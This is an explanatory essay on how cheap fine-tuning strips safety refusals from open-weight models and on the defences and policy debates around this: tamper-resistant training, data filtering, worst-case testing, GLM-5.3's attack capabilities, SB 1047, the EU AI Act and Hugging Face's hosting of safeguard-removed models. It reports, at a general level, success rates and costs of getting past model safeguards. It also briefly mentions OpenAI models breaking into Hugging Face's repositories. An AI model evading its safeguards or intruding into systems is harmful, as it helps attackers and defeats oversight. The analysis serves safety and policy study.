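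LoRA and 4-bit storage don't seem to cause the increase in harmfulness. Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model answer the training questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers using the same method. This time harmfulness rose only slightly. Something about the new content or its format seems to weaken the refusals.

The scores can also overstate the danger, because the judge measured compliance rather than harm. For example, it counted one model as complying with a request for insults when the model predicted that the economy would be a disaster.

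Someone who fine-tunes with PEFT should therefore test refusals before and after training, more than once, and with the settings their users will have. Keeping the adapter separate also helps, because switching it off restores the original refusals, whereas merging it makes any loss of refusals part of the model. A filter around the finished application is useful for well-meaning developers, who have no reason to remove it, though an attacker would.

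Closed services seem to have improved since 2024. When Fraser and colleagues put the same harmless data through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, GPT-4o-mini became less harmful, apparently because OpenAI had added safety measures. Partway through the tests, OpenAI warned the researchers that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, and they had to drop ten of the 440 questions. Henderson and colleagues had considered open and closed models about equally exposed wherever a company offers fine-tuning. That no longer looks right, at least for accidental loss of safeguards, because a company can't add such measures to copies of a model on other people's computers.

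### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training tries to produce safeguards that last through deliberate changes to the weights. In one family of methods, the training program simulates attacks on the model and penalizes weights that would become harmful afterwards. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that minimize

L(θ) + λ · E[H(a(θ))]

Here L(θ) measures how badly the model does on ordinary tasks. The term a(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack a, H measures how harmful the altered model is, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. The constant λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for resistance. The average includes only attacks the developer simulated, so a different kind of attack may still work.

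Researchers measure a safeguard's success by attacking the model and counting how many fine-tuning steps, or updates to the weights, it takes for the harmful behaviour to return. They also check the model's general abilities, because a safeguard that prevents harm by ruining those abilities leaves the model useless.

Safeguards have so far survived fine-tuning poorly. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning undoes standard safeguards within dozens of steps. Developers of stronger methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other groups attacked these models, even the best lasted only several hundred steps. Part of that gap may come from the different units, because one step usually processes several examples. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples would take about 310 steps. Methods that last longer tend to make the model lose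 much of its general knowledge and fluency.

A high step count may not deter anyone. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, but they consider that an open question. People can now also remove safeguards without fine-tuning, so making training very expensive would not be enough to protect the safeguards.

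The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes tamper-resistant training as promising but so far difficult to make robust. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites that judgement and adds that "unlearning", which is meant to delete dangerous knowledge from a trained model, has tended to hide the knowledge instead. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models.

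### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The alternative is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which automatic filters had removed material related to biological threats. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing material, the models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with earlier defences could withstand. The filtered models did no worse than the unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks.

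The filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. A model with a search tool might find such a text itself, and the developer of an open-weight model can't control which tools people attach. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model that lacks this knowledge may also search badly, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

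The filters also discarded many harmless documents, and it isn't clear whether larger models would need stricter filters. OpenAI, by contrast, found its own version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can keep whole fields of science or engineering out of a model, but that it does not produce lasting refusals or reliably remove a narrow topic. Cybersecurity is especially difficult because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Developers have to filter before pretraining, so the method can't protect models already in circulation.

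Even so, Tse and colleagues rank filtering among the most durable defences available in 2026, if developers combine it with other defences. Casper and colleagues hold a similar view, though O'Brien and Casper worked on *Deep Ignorance*. The evidence for filtering looks better than that for tamper-resistant training, but it mostly concerns biology.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer who can't rely on safeguards to survive fine-tuning can still measure what the model could do without them. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, reports that the resulting models did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" on its risk scale in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly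 increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

This kind of test assumes that someone will remove the safeguards, so whether they last doesn't affect it. The result still depends on how well the company attacks its own model and on what people later learn to do with the model. Later training can add a good deal to what the model can do, as Hugging Face's harness adapters did.

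The comparison with other open-weight models has another weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the concern that total risk can grow a great deal even if each release is little worse than the one before. The same report says the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. Those benefits include outside scrutiny and the chance for researchers without large budgets to build on existing models.

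To Casper and colleagues' knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model for which anyone had reported this kind of fine-tuning test before release. They reviewed the documentation of ten heavily downloaded models or model families released between January and October 2025, each from a different organization. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, if only in a sentence or two, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Developers may have done work they didn't report, and the survey doesn't cover models released since.

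The survey by Casper and colleagues included Z.ai's GLM-4.5, whose documentation mentioned none of the safety measures they looked for. A year later, Z.ai called worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release, in a framework it wrote with Concordia AI. The framework also cites evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models. If so, testing a model with its safeguards intact becomes less informative as models grow.

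### GLM-5.3 and cyberattacks

The strongest test of these arguments so far is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. The company trained it to find security vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so filtering the pretraining data would have made little sense. Z.ai first gave access to selected security partners. Tse and colleagues write that the company published the weights only after completing safety evaluations, but they do not say whether these included a fine-tuning test.

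On 29 September, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found that the model could build complete, working cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude, Anthropic's own model family. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, while also giving defenders a useful tool.

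*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts at a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56. If the attempts were independent, a difference of six could easily be chance. In a second test with 100 tasks, the two models scored 4% and 6%, while GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Vonk also puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, which is at least six times the figure for Llama 2 in 2023 but still little for a criminal group.

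Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that an open-weight competitor is dangerous. But government bodies that don't sell models broadly agree about this model's abilities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had assessed GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier and described it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI had also judged GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 similar in this field in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which is consistent with the tie between those two older models. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

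The comparison of safeguards is less convincing. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Anthropic automatically screens requests to its closed models and can shut down accounts, while downloaded models have no such filters. The simple techniques may therefore have failed against Claude because of these protections as well as its trained refusals. Their failure doesn't show that the refusals would survive if someone could download and fine-tune the weights.

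Keeping a model closed can still give defenders time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Such head starts may get shorter. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for those released in the first nine months of 2025.

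The AI researcher Nathan Lambert was more sceptical of the warnings. On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, he noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and argued that this weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). But a month is a short time, and an attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with a provider, so investigators may not learn which model was used.

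## Who should answer for modified models: the policy debate from 2024 to 2026

If someone fine-tunes an open-weight model until it stops refusing, and someone else uses the result to commit a crime, the criminal is plainly responsible. It is harder to say what the law should expect of the developer that published the weights, the person who changed them and the website that hosted the changed version. From 2024 to 2026, legislators and researchers debated this question and whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models at all.

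### The case against release

Open weights have "no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts it, because anyone can copy and share the files indefinitely. Because fine-tuning is so cheap, the developer's safeguards restrict only people who choose to keep them.

Licences have the same weakness, because a developer can hardly enforce a contract when it doesn't know who has its model. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes.

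The least cautious developer also ends up deciding for everyone whether a given kind of model becomes public. One company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after minimal testing. The people who would suffer from a cyberattack or an epidemic have no say in either decision, and many of them will never use the model.

Opponents of release don't find it reassuring that no catastrophe has happened yet. Models keep improving, and if nobody tests them properly before release, the first clear evidence that one is dangerous may be the harm it causes, by which time its weights would be on thousands of computers.

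### The case for release and the marginal-risk test

Supporters of open weights first point to their value for research. The experiments on emergent misalignment, in which researchers traced a model's bad behaviour to a single small adapter, required access to the model's internal calculations. A company could give outsiders that access to a closed model, but it would choose who got it and could withdraw it if it disliked the findings.

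Privacy is another argument for open weights. A hospital that trains an adapter to write clinical notes can keep its patients' records on its own machines. With a closed model, it would have to send them to another company and trust that company to protect them.

Open weights also let people who could never afford to train a large model compete. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) emphasizes countries in Africa, Latin America and other regions with little computing power. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres that cloud companies rent out, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. For most other countries, adapting someone else's weights is the realistic way to get a model that works in local languages and is under local control.

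None of this would matter much if release made catastrophes likely, so the argument depends on how much danger a release adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed assessing the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. An analyst first specifies the threat, then works out how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make it worse, asks how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

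Showing that an open-weight model can write convincing phishing emails, for example, doesn't establish that it adds risk, because criminals already write them by hand or with closed models, and spam filters catch many of them however they were written. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found the research at the time insufficient to say how much risk open models added.

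The test doesn't always favour release. GLM-5.3 could carry out attacks that its open-weight predecessor could not, which is the kind of evidence Kapoor and colleagues had found missing. The assessment also depends on how many flaws defenders had fixed by the time the weights came out and how many they have fixed since, and both remain uncertain.

Much of the disagreement is about who has to produce the evidence. Slow research favours release if critics must demonstrate added harm before a government restricts anything, but it favours keeping weights private if developers must demonstrate safety first. The framework of Kapoor and colleagues is a good way to organize the evidence, but it can't be used to decide what to do while there is little of it.

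### Whether restricting weights would miss the target

In April 2026 Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argued that restrictions on publishing model weights target the wrong thing. They are usually justified on the grounds that fine-tuning removes safeguards, but the twenty-cent attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. The weakness therefore exists wherever a company lets customers fine-tune a model, whether or not it publishes the weights, and restricting publication would block only one way to exploit it.

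However, a fine-tuning service can watch its customers and cut them off. The twenty-cent attack dates from 2023, and by the time the Canadian researchers tested OpenAI's service, it had become harder to weaken, at least by accident. The attack showed that trained refusals are equally fragile in open and closed models, but closed models have other protections, and those have improved.

Gomes partly accepts this. He says that people who run a model at home avoid the monitoring that cloud services make possible, and that subsidized, monitored cloud access could keep more activity where someone can audit it. His argument is therefore weakest if it is taken to mean that closed services are just as exposed.

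The argument is stronger as a warning that users would go elsewhere. If one country's developers stop publishing weights, users can download another country's models, and a US restriction would not have stopped Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3. Gomes also points to the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The comparison is limited because smugglers can buy chips that are on sale somewhere, whereas a model that no developer releases has to be stolen or rebuilt. Withholding weights can therefore delay the spread of an ability, even if it can't keep that ability scarce forever.

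Gomes would rather put the controls in hardware. Chips could record training runs in a form that outsiders can verify, and limit the computation available to anyone who doesn't take part. This might work for the huge clusters that train new models. It looks much less promising for cheap fine-tuning, which people can do in a day on cards they already have at home, which have no such mechanism. He acknowledges that older hardware is a problem for the transition, but for fine-tuning it may be the main obstacle.

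### Releasing models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues want to replace the choice between open and closed models with tiers of openness. A developer would assess each model's risks and open it only as far as the evidence of safety justified. It would release models with little potential for harm freely and restrict or withhold those that posed a credible threat.

One attraction is that the strictest rules would not apply to most open models. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times as large as others. Size is an imperfect guide to danger, but it would be odd to apply the same rules to a small model that sorts emails and one that can find flaws in a browser.

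The proposal places the burden of proof on the developer, so it is only as good as the developer's tests. Those tests should measure what the model could do after somebody has removed its safeguards and trained it further, as OpenAI tried to do before releasing gpt-oss. Even a careful test can go out of date, and the developer can't then move a published model to a stricter tier. A cautious scheme would need to leave some margin for improvements nobody has thought of yet.

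A standard for open releases would also need someone to enforce it. In mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues found no such standard that developers commonly followed, and company safety frameworks were voluntary. Meta had published a new series of open-weight models without publicly assessing them against its own framework.

### Where the law draws the line

California nearly made original developers answer for cheap modifications of their models. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model would have taken on a developer's duties only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ further operations and spent more than $10 million.

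Below that threshold, the modified model counted as a derivative of the original. The original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to be able to shut the model down, but only the copies it controlled.

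Supporters of open weights considered this the bill's worst feature because it made a developer answerable for what strangers did with its model. But holding only the person who modified the model responsible would leave a serious gap. Someone who spends a few hundred dollars on removing safeguards probably can't pay for a disaster and may never be found, while the original developer has the money and expertise to test the model before release. The bill also required only reasonable care, so a developer that had honestly tested the worst case could have cited that test in its defence, even if something later went wrong.

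Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His stated objection was to its thresholds rather than its treatment of derivatives. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI asked the Commerce Department for advice on "dual-use foundation models", powerful general models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The definition included models with safeguards if they would pose such a threat without them. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) replied in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Using the marginal-risk approach, NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It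 also recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act if the risks grew. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. For open-weight models, that power would be useful mainly before the weights are published. One proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Applying that rule to open weights would require deciding how much others can modify a model before it no longer counts as the original developer's.

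The European Union's AI Act gives duties to the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it was trained. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If modifiers can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models in the Act's highest-risk class and a third of 10²³ for the rest. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider has to document only the modification. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach the threshold at the time, but it expected more to do so later.

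### Why a LoRA run falls far below the thresholds

A common estimate for the computation in full training is six operations per parameter for every token. LoRA saves about a third of that, which leaves four. For a model with N parameters, pretrained on D tokens and fine-tuned on T tokens, the LoRA run's share of the original computation is therefore about

4NT / 6ND = (2/3) × (T/D)

To reach a third of the original training computation, someone using LoRA would need to train on half as many tokens as the developer did, whatever the model's size.

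Guanaco, the chatbot that Dettmers and colleagues trained in a day on one card, fell far short of the European threshold. If its 9,209 conversations averaged 500 tokens and the program went through them three times, it trained on about 13.8 million tokens, which takes roughly 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations for a model with 65 billion parameters. Meta trained the original LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 1.8 × 10²³, about 50,000 times as much as the Guanaco run. At the same pace, one card would need nearly 140 years to reach it.

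California's compute threshold was even higher, at about eight million times the compute used for the Guanaco run. The bill also set a cost threshold of $10 million, more than 8,000 times the reported $1,200 cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards.

Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous changes can require very little computation. He is right that computation is a poor measure of danger here. But a threshold low enough to catch such changes would also require documentation from the cook with a few hundred recipes and almost everyone else who uses PEFT, while criminals would ignore it. A duty based on what a modification does, such as one on people who knowingly distribute models without safeguards, would fit the problem better, although somebody would still have to decide which models it covered.

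Other European rules apply to the finished product. Gomes notes that companies deploying modified models can be liable under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A business that substantially changes a product outside the original manufacturer's control can count as its manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads an adapter for free would usually be exempt. The directive gives a company selling a homework app a good reason to check whether fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals, but it does little about anonymous uploaders.

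### What Hugging Face allows on its site

Hugging Face makes the fine-tuning tools and hosts many of the resulting models, so it can remove a model even when nobody can identify who made it. In a 2025 submission to the White House, the company asked the government to treat open-source AI as fundamental to progress and argued that open, traceable systems could be more secure. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, signed the July 2026 letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which more than 200 companies and organizations supported, according to NVIDIA.

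Delangue found support for this position in an attack on his own company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's repositories. Artificial Studio (2026) recounts that he blamed Hugging Face's own engineering mistakes. He also said that his staff had resolved the incident with a Chinese open-weight model, in a version published by Nvidia, because they couldn't use proprietary models for the job. This is a good example of defenders needing a model they control. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, added that openness favours defence because defenders outnumber attackers. His argument is less convincing, since one attacker needs only one unrepaired system.

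Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. These were only about 0.2% of the 3 million models on Hugging Face, but their share of uploads doesn't show how many people download them or why.

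In early October, Hugging Face removed one model that its maker had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber operations. Other models with similar marketing stayed up, as did others by the same uploader, including at least one that users can access only after accepting conditions. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only that one.

The word "designed" is part of the difficulty. A model without safeguards will help with an attack, but it will also help a novelist write a murder scene or a security team test its own network. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that the process just makes a model answer questions. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that he also said most of the demand came from legitimate research. George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, called such models "certainly problematic"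 because they give anyone, whatever their intentions, abilities close to the best available.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that these models help professionals who look for vulnerabilities and that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves. But he was concerned about distributing models with the safeguards already removed to everybody, and he thought Hugging Face should discuss its hosting policy. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thought the risks outweighed the possible benefits. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse, said he felt "a bit torn" and wanted ways to customize a model without removing nearly all its restrictions.

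Woodward's distinction seems the most useful one for a hosting site. Removing an upload won't stop a skilled attacker, but it hinders the much larger number of people who can download a file but couldn't have made it. Hugging Face could at least apply its existing rule consistently to models advertised for attacks, without having to judge their makers' hidden intentions. The thousands of models with no stated purpose are a harder case, and removing them would affect legitimate researchers more.

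### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Nvidia, which has a large stake in open models, may soon make these decisions. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, with about $11.9 billion going to shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining employees. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the platform would stay open to models from every developer, support competing chips and cloud services, and let users build and deploy without Nvidia hardware. If Nvidia keeps that promise, Accelerate should continue to support rival chips such as Google's TPUs. Accelerate and PEFT are also open source, so other developers could continue them independently.

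Nvidia has a commercial reason to want open models to flourish, because people who download them usually run them on Nvidia GPUs (Fortune, 2026). The company's filing on its purchase of Hugging Face lists government restrictions on open models as a risk to the platform, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026). As owner, Nvidia would have little incentive to remove popular models, though it would have more to lose than a small company if one of them caused a scandal.

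US officials have been more concerned about competition. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a Justice Department inquiry into whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), the deal still needed regulatory clearance on 4 December, and the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027.
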